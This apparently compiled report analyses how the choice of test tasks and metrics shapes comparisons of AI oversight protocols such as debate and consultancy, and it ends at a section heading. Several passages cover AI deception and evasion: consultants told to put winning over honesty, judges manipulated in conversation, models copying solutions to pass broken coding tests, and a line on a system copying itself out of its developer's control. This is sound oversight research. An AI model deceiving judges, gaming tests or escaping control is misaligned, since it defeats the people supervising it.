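# How the Choice of Test Tasks Shapes Comparisons of AI Oversight Protocols

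## How oversight protocols are tested, and what a task contributes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that this relies on raters being able to judge whether an answer is correct. If they cannot, training rewards whatever looks right to them. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, assesses a stronger system's answers, usually with help from a strong system. The verdicts can be used as a training signal. They can also be used after training, when a person has to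 decide whether to accept a particular answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes.

Researchers compare protocols by running them on questions whose answers they already know and counting how often the judge reaches the correct answer. This ranks the protocols on those questions, but the ranking may not hold on others.

### The protocols

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They reasoned that a false claim is risky when an opponent can expose it, so a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

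In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. In the assigned form, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a baseline for debate, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, present this as a simulated worst case of human feedback, in which raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They also concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object more bluntly that a judge in debate always hears both sides, while a judge in assigned consultancy hears only the wrong side half the time.

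Open consultancy, which Roger proposed in 2024, meets that objection by letting the consultant argue for the answer it would choose. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, also chooses which answer to defend, and the other has to argue against it. Both formats are closer to how a developer would use a protocol in training, but they partly measure how often current models are right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the system is usually right, the judge scores very well even though no oversight has taken place.

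In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use proposer-critic debate. One system writes and defends an answer, a second may agree or disagree with it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. Neither system has to argue for a position it thinks is wrong.

Direct answering is the baseline without any help: the judge answers alone. Where the question concerns a text, it comes in two versions, one in which the judge has to answer without the text and one in which the judge can read it. (The names vary. Elasky and colleagues use "Direct QA" for a model solving the task from scratch, which they treat as a measure of difficulty. The nearest thing in their study to an unaided judge is a run in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, with no arguments attached.)

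### One question, from benchmark to verdict

QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, includes this question about a story: "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The four options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. The answer key gives "being lost and alone". Kenton and colleagues, whose procedure largely follows an earlier one by Khan and colleagues, would use such a question as follows.

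The experimenters first cut the item to two options, the right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, say "living forever". A blind guess now succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. The item may also be easier because the draw can discard the most tempting wrong answer.

Two copies of the same strong model then play Alice and Bob. Alice always defends whichever option comes first, and the order is random, so chance decides which debater defends the correct answer. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. In each of three rounds, each debater reasons in private and then writes an argument of at most 150 words, quoting passages from the story as evidence. A program searches the story for each quote and marks it as verified or unverified. In the usual version, the debaters argue simultaneously, so each sees only the opponent's arguments from earlier rounds. Each debater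 is instructed to list the flaws in the opponent's case in round two and to answer the opponent's criticisms in round three. In the main experiments, each debater drafts four candidate arguments per round, and the debating model picks the most persuasive.

The judge reads the transcript and replies with the number of one option. If that option is "being lost and alone", the verdict counts as correct. Kenton and colleagues repeat this for 128 questions from each set and report the share of correct verdicts.

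For assigned consultancy, they run the same item twice, once with the consultant defending "being lost and alone" and once with it defending "living forever". The judge asks the consultant a question between rounds, and they instruct the consultant to put winning above honesty. For open consultancy, they reuse the assigned runs in which the consultant was assigned the answer it gives when asked directly. For direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two options but not the story, so it has little information for choosing between them.

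In proposer-critic debate, which has no options to cut, the proposer writes a solution and the critic commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. Both then speak for two rounds, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. One label may be right much more often than the other, so a judge who always gave that label could look accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two labels' F1 scores. Each label's F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, and recall *R* is the share of solutions deserving that label that receive it.

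Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject judge accuracy altogether as the yardstick. What matters for training, in their view, is how much better an AI system does under the protocol by arguing for the truth. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing a system argue for that. If a judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate conversations and need not add up to one. In simultaneous debate between identical debaters the two conversations coincide, because someone always argues the other side, and the measure then tracks the judge's accuracy. In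 consultancy it does not. Two studies can thus rank the same protocols differently without disagreeing about anything that happened, and any claim about the influence of the task has to allow for that first.

### The question sets

Two of the main question sets pair each question with a text. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and write four-option questions about them. The answer key is the majority vote of annotators who read the whole text. Other annotators had 45 seconds per question, and the half of the questions that most of them got wrong forms a "hard" subset. For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) took yes/no queries that people had typed into Google, such as whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup.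 An annotator then found a Wikipedia passage that settles each query and marked the answer. The passages average 108 tokens.

Three sets resemble exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a later test suite that includes MMLU, also counts exact matches with the right option. GPQA, by Rein and colleagues, has very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with an expert's explanation of the right answer. The questions are intended to be hard to answer even with a web search. MMMU, by Yue and colleagues, has college-level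 multiple-choice questions that combine text with images. A model scores on GPQA and MMMU by choosing the option in the answer key.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is designed to elicit false answers. It contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. Each question has lists of true and false reference answers. Human raters score free-text replies against these lists, and a multiple-choice version uses them as options.

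Two more sets cover logic and arithmetic. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, in which a program writes the questions. It generates a small hierarchy of concepts, builds a proof by walking up the hierarchy, and turns both into English. A question might read: "Every cat is a carnivore. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous." Each question has exactly one proof, and the answer follows from it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with a number as its answer.

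Neither PrOntoQA nor GSM8K comes in a form that two debaters can argue over. For PrOntoQA, Kenton and colleagues paired the correct chain of reasoning with a copy in which they had swapped "is" and "is not". For GSM8K, they had a model write 32 short programs per problem and ran them. They kept one program that produced the right number and one that did not, so the debaters on this task argue about code.

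Elasky and colleagues use two task sets that a computer can grade without answer options. CodeContests+, by Wang and colleagues, consists of competitive-programming problems. A solution counts as correct if it passes test cases that a language model wrote to replace the weaker ones in an older set. In ARC-AGI-2, by Chollet and colleagues, the solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another and must produce the output that the same rule gives on a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the hidden target.

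### What a task brings to the experiment

The choice of question set partly determines why the judge needs help. On QuALITY, the debaters can see the story and the judge cannot, which is an information gap. On MMLU or GSM8K, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task, which is a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues argue that the capability gap is the one to study, because future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge as well as in what they have read. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a tool gap on GSM8K by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. The gap also depends on the set-up. Kenton and colleagues run GPQA once unchanged and once with the expert's explanation given to the debaters, so they use the same questions to study both capability and information gaps.

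A task's second contribution is what the judge already knows, or wrongly believes, about its questions. BoolQ with its passage withheld looks like an information gap, but a judge that learned from Wikipedia in training may already know the answer. MMLU's compilers collected practice papers from the open web, so those papers may also have been in a model's training data (known as contamination). PrOntoQA can avoid this by using invented concepts, which leave the judge nothing to recall. TruthfulQA raises a different problem, since its questions target false beliefs that a judge may firmly hold.

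The judge's prior knowledge limits headroom, the distance between its unaided accuracy and the highest score the task allows. If a judge is right 95% of the time without help, a protocol can raise its accuracy by at most five points. Elasky and colleagues looked for test material and found that most available benchmarks were either saturated, meaning that models already score near the top, or noisily labelled.

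Tasks also differ in how easily a judge can check an argument. A verified quotation from a story does appear in the story, but it may not support the claim it accompanies. In PrOntoQA, the judge can check each step of a proof against the premises. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and a patient judge can trace the program on that input. On a question about law or medicine, the judge often has only one confident assertion to weigh against another. If debate works by exposing lies, its success should depend a good deal on how easily the judge can confirm that a claim is a lie.

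The answer key also limits a task, because a debater who argues well for the better answer loses the point if the key is wrong. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, and new readers agreed with the key on 93.5% of a sample. BoolQ's key is usually one annotator's reading. When three of BoolQ's authors relabelled 110 items, they agreed with the key on about 90%, and roughly half of the discrepancies were debatable questions rather than mistakes. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the TruthfulQA answers they checked, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checkers' errors.

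The answer format also matters, because choosing between two given options differs from deciding whether one long piece of work is correct.

### Why the answers have to be known

Oversight protocols are meant for questions that nobody on the judge's side can answer, but experimenters test them almost entirely on questions with known answers. They need those answers to check the judge's verdicts and to assign roles to the systems being judged. To find out whether a protocol favours honesty, they need one system to argue for the truth and another to argue for a falsehood, and, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note, they can only instruct a model to play either part if they know which answer is correct.

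So the difficulty has to be artificial. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues formalised one way to create it, called sandwiching, in which less expert people work with a model and try to match a more expert group. Kenton and colleagues replace the experts with the answer key and the less expert people with a weaker model. Elasky and colleagues similarly describe code and logic as testbeds that are hard enough for weak judges to fail often and structured enough for the experimenters to audit every verdict.

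This arrangement rests on assumptions that a benchmark cannot itself test. One is that a model instructed to defend a wrong answer behaves like a model that tries to deceive without being told to. Another is that a protocol that succeeds on questions with known answers will also succeed on questions without them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise both issues and acknowledge that some protocols may work well only when the correct answer is available.

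Findings on debate are uneven, and the choice of task may explain some of the disagreement. Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile the earlier studies fully because the studies differ in protocol, task and judge all at once. The cleanest way to measure the task's contribution is to hold the procedure, models and measure fixed and change only the questions, as Kenton and colleagues did across nine sets. Much of the other early work on debate between language models used QuALITY alone, so most disagreements have to be examined by comparing papers that also differ in other ways.

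## What calculation shows: difficulty, base rates and wrong answer keys

Some effects of changing the questions on a protocol ranking follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose that each of two protocols corrects a fixed share of the judge's mistakes and introduces new mistakes at a fixed rate, however hard the questions are. Their ranking can still reverse when the questions get easier.

### Repairing and spoiling

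Let *b* be the judge's accuracy without help. A protocol repairs a share *r* of the judge's wrong answers. It also spoils a share *s* of the right ones, for instance when a fluent debater talks the judge out of the correct option. The judge starts with a share 1 − *b* of the questions wrong and *b* right, so the protocol gains (1 − *b*)*r* and loses *bs*. The net change in accuracy is

(1 − *b*)*r* − *bs*.

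This is zero when *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s*). The protocol helps when *b* is below that break-even point and does harm when *b* is above it, because the judge then has few mistakes to repair and many right answers to lose.

This example compares two protocols with invented rates. Protocol A is persuasive in both directions, with *r* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.1. Protocol B is less persuasive in both, with *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.02.

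| Judge's unaided accuracy | Change under A (points) | Change under B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15.0 | +9.0 |
| 60% | +10.0 | +6.8 |
| 70% | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| 80% | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| 90% | −5.0 | +0.2 |

The two protocols swap ranks at *b* ≈ 0.71, where both add 4.3 points. In general, they swap at *b* = Δ*r*/(Δ*r* + Δ*s*), where Δ*r* and Δ*s* are the differences between their repair rates and between their spoil rates. This crossing exists only if the protocol that repairs more also spoils more. A protocol that repairs more and spoils less wins at every level of difficulty.

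Accuracy with and without help on a single task is not enough to determine the two rates, *r* and *s*. A rise from 50% to 65% is consistent with protocol A, but also with a protocol that repairs 30% of mistakes and spoils no correct answers. On a task where the judge starts at 90%, the second protocol would raise accuracy by three percentage points, while A would lower it by five. Predicting the result on the next task therefore requires comparing the verdicts with and without help on each question and calculating *r* and *s* separately.

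Researchers who study self-correction, in which a language model revises its own answers, use the same decomposition. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines a "confidence level", the probability that a model keeps a right answer (1 − *s*), and a "critique score", the probability that it corrects a wrong one (*r*). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies these rates to repeated rounds and, based on an empirical check, treats them as constant. Accuracy then moves towards the break-even point, *r*/(*r* + *s*), whatever its starting value, and levels off there. A would level off at 80% and B, more slowly, at 91%.

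Even if *r* and *s* stay constant from round to round on one dataset, they may well differ between datasets. When a task is easy for the judge, its few remaining mistakes may be hard to correct because they come from a firm false belief or a wrong answer key, which would lower *r*. When a task is hard, many of the judge's right answers are lucky guesses that an opponent can easily argue it out of, which would raise *s*.

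In the extreme case, the judge knows nothing, as when it answers a two-option question about a story it has not read, so its starting answer is a guess. If help brings it to accuracy *a*, its final answer is right with probability *a* whether its first guess was right or wrong, so *r* = *a* and *s* = 1 − *a*. The two rates then add up to one, and *b* drops out of the final accuracy.

Something close to this can happen even when the judge sees everything. Elasky and colleagues re-judged their finished CodeContests+ transcripts with a stronger model from the same family. Debate's lead over consultancy in macro-F1 shrank from 0.140 to 0.033, because consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while debate barely moved, from 0.833 to 0.837. A judge that largely adopts the critic's verdict would produce this pattern, since its own ability would then matter little. The size of debate's advantage on a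 task therefore depends on the judge as much as on the questions, and *b* describes the two together.

### Ceilings and sampling error

No protocol can gain more than the headroom, 1 − *b*, so when the judge starts at 90% accuracy, two protocols that both help can differ by at most ten points.

Dividing each gain by the headroom does not make tasks comparable, because the rescaled gain, *r* − *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*), still depends on *b*. The factor *b*/(1 − *b*) grows from 1 at 50% accuracy to 9 at 90%. Over that range, Protocol A's rescaled gain falls from 30% of the headroom to −50%, even though *r* and *s* stay the same.

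Small differences are also hard to measure. The standard error of an accuracy *a* over *n* questions is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 80% over 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues drew from each set, the standard error is 3.5 points, giving a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 points. Comparing two protocols on separate questions adds more noise. At *b* = 0.5, A and B would score 65% and 59%. With 128 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so B would score higher in roughly one experiment in six, although A is better.

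Running both protocols on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which their verdicts differ add noise. If the verdicts differ on a tenth of 128 shared questions, the interval around a difference of zero is plus or minus 5.5 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points would require about 960 shared questions. If each protocol had separate questions and accuracy was near 80%, it would require about 3,100 questions per protocol.

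The size of the question set thus limits what anyone can conclude from it. On 976 problems from CodeContests+, Elasky and colleagues estimated one gain from debate at 0.140 in macro-F1, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.178. On the 120 problems in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set, a gain of the same size had a wider interval, from 0.061 to 0.227. For two pairs of models, debate made no measurable difference, but the study could reliably have detected only effects above roughly 0.033 and 0.046. They therefore conclude only that any gain for these pairs is smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

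Testing on many task sets also raises the chance of a false positive. If two protocols are equally good and an experimenter compares them on nine independent sets at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 37%. Some reversals in a table of results across tasks may therefore be due to chance rather than to the tasks.

GPQA, which is often used to test the capability gap, has little headroom left for current models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and scores between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other models. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they are close to those on *GPQA Diamond*, a scoreboard from the separate evaluation company Vals AI, where the top score on 1 September was 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.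 *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had already called the set "clearly saturated" in May.

These scores come from strong models answering alone. An oversight experiment can use a weaker judge, but the debaters have to be better than the judge. If the weakest model in OpenAI's list judged the strongest and adopted all its answers, it would gain only 3.4 points, or about four questions in a sample of 128. An older or smaller judge would leave more room for improvement, but the result would then describe a supervisor that a developer with access to current models would have little reason to use.

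### Wrong answer keys

Some of the last few percent on any test may be mistakes in the key. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, that a share *e* of its keys are wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the judge's. The scorer credits the judge in two cases: when judge and key are both right, and when both are wrong, since with two answers they must then agree. If the judge's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is

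*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*.

The leading *e* is the same for every protocol, so it cancels in a comparison, and the measured difference between two protocols is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A true ten-point lead looks like eight points when 10% of the keys are wrong and four points when 30% are wrong, and it disappears when half are wrong. Because the sampling error does not shrink with the lead, detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many questions, or 1.6 times as many at 10% and over six times at 30%.

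The factor depends on the answer format. On a free-form question, a judge's wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key, so the factor is close to 1 − *e*. On a four-option question, it is 1 − 4*e*/3 if wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. When experimenters cut four options to two, they keep the keyed answer and draw one of the other three at random. This differs from the simple two-answer case because, if the key is wrong, the true answer is drawn only a third of the time. Otherwise the debaters argue over two false answers, and the experimenters record a verdict for the keyed one as correct.

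If errors in the answer key are unrelated to the judge's errors and affect fewer than half the questions, they narrow the measured gap between protocols but don't reverse their order. The order can reverse when the wrong keys cluster on the questions where the protocols differ. Suppose a test has 100 two-answer questions, and two protocols tie on 80 easy ones with correct keys. On the other 20, one protocol leads the judge to the truth 80% of the time and the other 50%. If 12 of those 20 questions have wrong keys, which is 12% of the whole test, the better protocol scores 44% on the 20 questions and the worse one scores 50%.

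### What audits found in 2026

Audits of three test sets, published in 2026, suggest that both large error rates and clustering are realistic. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues used these sets for their main comparisons. The audits matter because expert vetting and computer grading make a set attractive for testing oversight. Experts had vetted two of these sets before release, and a computer can grade all three.

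SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from open-source projects, and a submission counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one description concerned a single bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

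The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model tended to fail them. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 are faulty. Most of the problems that the strong model found hard were faulty, and a researcher would expect oversight protocols to differ on such problems.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The estimates differ partly because "broken" is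 a wider category than "unsolvable", but they also show that *e* is uncertain by ten points or more.

Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro reject correct work, while others check so little that incomplete work passes. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The latter figure is higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI considers sound, so the models must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and copying is another way to pass a broken task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

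The direction of the errors matters a good deal when the judge has to label a solution as correct or incorrect, because overly strict tests favour a suspicious judge. Suppose there are 100 valid and 100 invalid solutions. Under one protocol, the judge accepts 90 of the valid ones and rejects 70 of the invalid ones, for 160 right verdicts. Under another, it accepts 80 and rejects 78, for 158. If the tests wrongly fail 30 of the valid solutions, independently of the judge's verdicts, the first protocol's expected score drops to 136 and the second's to 140. The second protocol moves ahead because its judge rejected more of the valid solutions that the tests also rejected.

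The third case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, which mathematicians wrote and vetted. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and adopted 10% as a cautious estimate. Then in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the set, about four times the cautious estimate.

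Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. The formula for free-form answers predicts this when errors in the key are more or less unrelated to which model is answering. The result is somewhat reassuring, but these models' scores were far apart, and two protocols with the same debaters and judge usually differ by much less.

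### Accuracy and its rivals

When experimenters assign the right answer to a debater or consultant half the time, right and wrong claims are equally common. In open formats, the AI system chooses what to defend, so the mix depends on how often it solves the task. Elasky and colleagues used proposers that solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of the problems. A harder task would have given the judge more wrong solutions to reject and fewer right ones to accept.

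Let *c* be the share of proposed solutions that are correct, *u* the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *v* the share of wrong ones it rejects. Accuracy is *cu* + (1 − *c*)*v*, so the weights on *u* and *v* depend on the task through *c*. Balanced accuracy is (*u* + *v*)/2, which weights them equally on every task. Youden's J, a statistic for evaluating diagnostic tests, is *u* + *v* − 1, which is zero for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and one for a perfect judge. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when *c* is one half, which is why the choice between them hardly came up while experimenters assigned the answers.

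Macro-F1 lies in between because it averages over the two verdicts, but each verdict's F1 includes precision, which depends on *c*. The table compares two imaginary judges. The lenient one accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 40% of wrong ones. The strict one accepts 80% and rejects 70%.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Accuracy, lenient / strict | Macro-F1, lenient / strict | Balanced accuracy, lenient / strict |
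|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.675 / 0.750 | 0.648 / 0.749 | 0.675 / 0.750 |
| 80% | 0.840 / 0.780 | 0.702 / 0.707 | 0.675 / 0.750 |
| 90% | 0.895 / 0.790 | 0.687 / 0.636 | 0.675 / 0.750 |

Both judges stay the same from row to row. The lenient judge has higher accuracy than the strict one once more than two thirds of the solutions are correct, and its macro-F1 becomes higher at a little above 80% correct. The strict judge has higher balanced accuracy throughout.

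Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for Youden's J when choosing a judge for comparing models, because accuracy, precision and F1 depend on how common each class is. Precision and F1 also depend on which class is called positive, a problem macro-F1 avoids by averaging over both classes. A short calculation supports the choice of J. If a model's true pass rate is *c*, the judge reports a pass rate of (1 − *v*) + *c*J. The difference between two models' reported rates is therefore J times the true difference. The factor 1 − 2*e* for a faulty answer key is a special case, since a key that errs at rate *e* on both correct and incorrect answers has a J of 1 − 2*e*.

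A public exchange in 2026 about the results of Elasky and colleagues centered on this choice. They had picked macro-F1 partly because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer. In their example, the judge always agrees with the proposer, and 60.8% of the proposed answers are right. The judge's accuracy is therefore 60.8%, which seems better than chance, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, the average of F1 scores of 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

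A critic replied that macro-F1 is itself biased towards judges that use both labels about equally. On a balanced set, he pointed out, a judge that guesses at random and says "correct" half the time has an F1 of 0.5. He put the figure at 0.18 for a random guesser that says "correct" 90% of the time. If debate led judges to use both labels about equally and consultancy led them to agree most of the time, debate would look far better even if both sets of verdicts were random.

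The objection is sound, but the critic's second figure, 0.18, is not macro-F1. For the label "correct", precision is 0.5 and recall 0.9, so F1 is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. For the label "incorrect", precision is 0.5 and recall 0.1, so F1 is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, which is close to the critic's figure. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.40. The spurious advantage in his example is therefore about 0.1 instead of 0.32, which is still large compared with the gains of 0.14 to 0.16 that the study reported.

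The spurious share of those gains depends on how often the judges said "correct", which the researchers checked. On CodeContests+ with the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the bias accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. The researchers also recomputed the comparisons with Youden's J and still found a significant advantage for debate wherever they had reported one. On the same Qwen pair, debate led by 7.6 points in accuracy and 14.3 in balanced accuracy, so the choice of measure nearly doubled the apparent benefit but did not change which protocol came first.

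It could have changed the order under a different mix of answers. Elasky and colleagues report how the judge's acceptance rates changed when it saw the critic's opening as well as the proposed solution. For that Qwen pair, acceptance of correct solutions rose by 1.8 points and acceptance of wrong ones fell by 35.0. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, acceptance rose by 33.3 points for correct answers and by 8.5 for wrong ones. Opus 4.6 solved about 60% of the problems, so the opening raised accuracy by about 17 points. If the proposer had solved fewer than a fifth of the problems and the shifts had been the same, the opening would have lowered accuracy.

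Balanced accuracy and J remove the influence of *c*, but they treat the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is doubtful for training. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Readers who agree will want to see the two rates separately, because no single average of them suits every use.

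### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

The agent score difference of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues is the gap between two log probabilities, and it differs even more from accuracy. In the earlier example, where the judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge always picks the answer it considers more likely, it sides with the consultant both times. Its accuracy under assigned consultancy is then 50%, no better than chance, even though the consultant scores slightly higher when honest.

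To describe how an AI system might respond to such an incentive, they use a formula in which the odds of arguing for the truth grow exponentially with the score difference. With their temperature parameter set to one, the system in this example would argue for the true answer only 57% of the time, so a positive score difference can be a weak incentive to be honest.

They argue against accuracy using OpenTrust, an imaginary protocol whose judge always trusts the system. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of GSM8K, it chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% there and beat most protocols that involve a weak judge. On a task that the system usually gets wrong, OpenTrust would come last. Its accuracy equals the system's own solve rate, so its place in a ranking depends entirely on which questions the experimenters chose. Its agent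 score difference and Youden's J are both zero on every task, because the judge believes true and false answers alike with probability one.

The two measures are more similar than they look. Logarithms become infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace them with a score based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*(true) − *p*(false)). Youden's J is also a difference, the rate at which the judge accepts correct claims minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

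In a trial on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on this scale, whose maximum is 2. The judge alone scored 1.24. A protocol in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and cannot ask questions scored 1.23, and the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. On these problems, the judge was much less able to favour the truth after a conversation with a consultant than when it worked alone. The researchers suspect that the interaction makes the judge easier to manipulate. They describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. Consultancy's low scores are the more striking result, since debate's lead over the unaided judge is modest.

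Comparisons that use the agent score difference still depend on the choice of task. For a judge that answers alone, the score is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to the true answer. On a question about a story the judge hasn't seen, those odds are even, so the score is zero. A judge that is 95% sure of the right answer starts at 2.9, and a protocol then has more room to lower that confidence than to raise it.

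### Averaging over unlike tasks

Researchers with results from several tasks often want one overall figure, and the mix of tasks then helps determine which protocol wins. Suppose an experimenter tests two invented protocols, A and B, on a hard set of questions, where the judge starts at 50%, and an easy set, where the judge starts at 90%. A leads by 6 points on the hard set and trails by 5.2 on the easy one. A wins in the pooled average if more than 46% of the questions come from the hard set.

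The weights can come from the sizes of the question sets, without anyone choosing them deliberately. Suppose the hard set has 120 questions and the easy one 976, the sizes of the ARC-AGI-2 and CodeContests+ samples that Elasky and colleagues used and reported separately. If every question counts equally, A lowers accuracy by 2.8 points and B raises it by 1.2. If each set counts equally, A raises accuracy by 5.0 points and B by 4.6. The same data therefore favor B under the first average and A under the second.

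Missing results can distort comparisons similarly. Suppose protocol A scores 62% on hard questions and 92% on easy ones, while protocol B scores 60% and 90%. If failed runs leave A with 70% hard questions and B with 30%, their pooled scores are 71% and 81%, so A appears ten points worse even though it is better on both kinds of question. Elasky and colleagues guard against this by comparing formats only on questions for which every format produced a valid result.

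Measures that correct for the mix of right and wrong answers within a task can be badly wrong when verdicts are pooled across tasks. Suppose 90% of the proposed solutions are correct in an easy set, and 10% are correct in a hard set of the same size. A judge that accepts everything in the easy set and rejects everything in the hard set has a Youden's J of zero on each, because it never distinguishes a good solution from a bad one. But when the verdicts are pooled, the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and only 10% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.8 even though the judge has only separated the easy set from the hard one. Computing J within each set and then averaging gives the correct value of zero.

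Even a sound average can hide the cases that matter most for safety. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work examine a protocol's worst agent score difference as well as its mean, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses may be enough for a capable system to copy itself out of its developer's control.

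## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the text

Most of the early evidence in favour of debate comes from tasks with an information gap, where the judge cannot see the text. The judge has only two options to choose from, so its accuracy starts close to 50%, and a protocol has plenty of room to improve it.

### The pixel game

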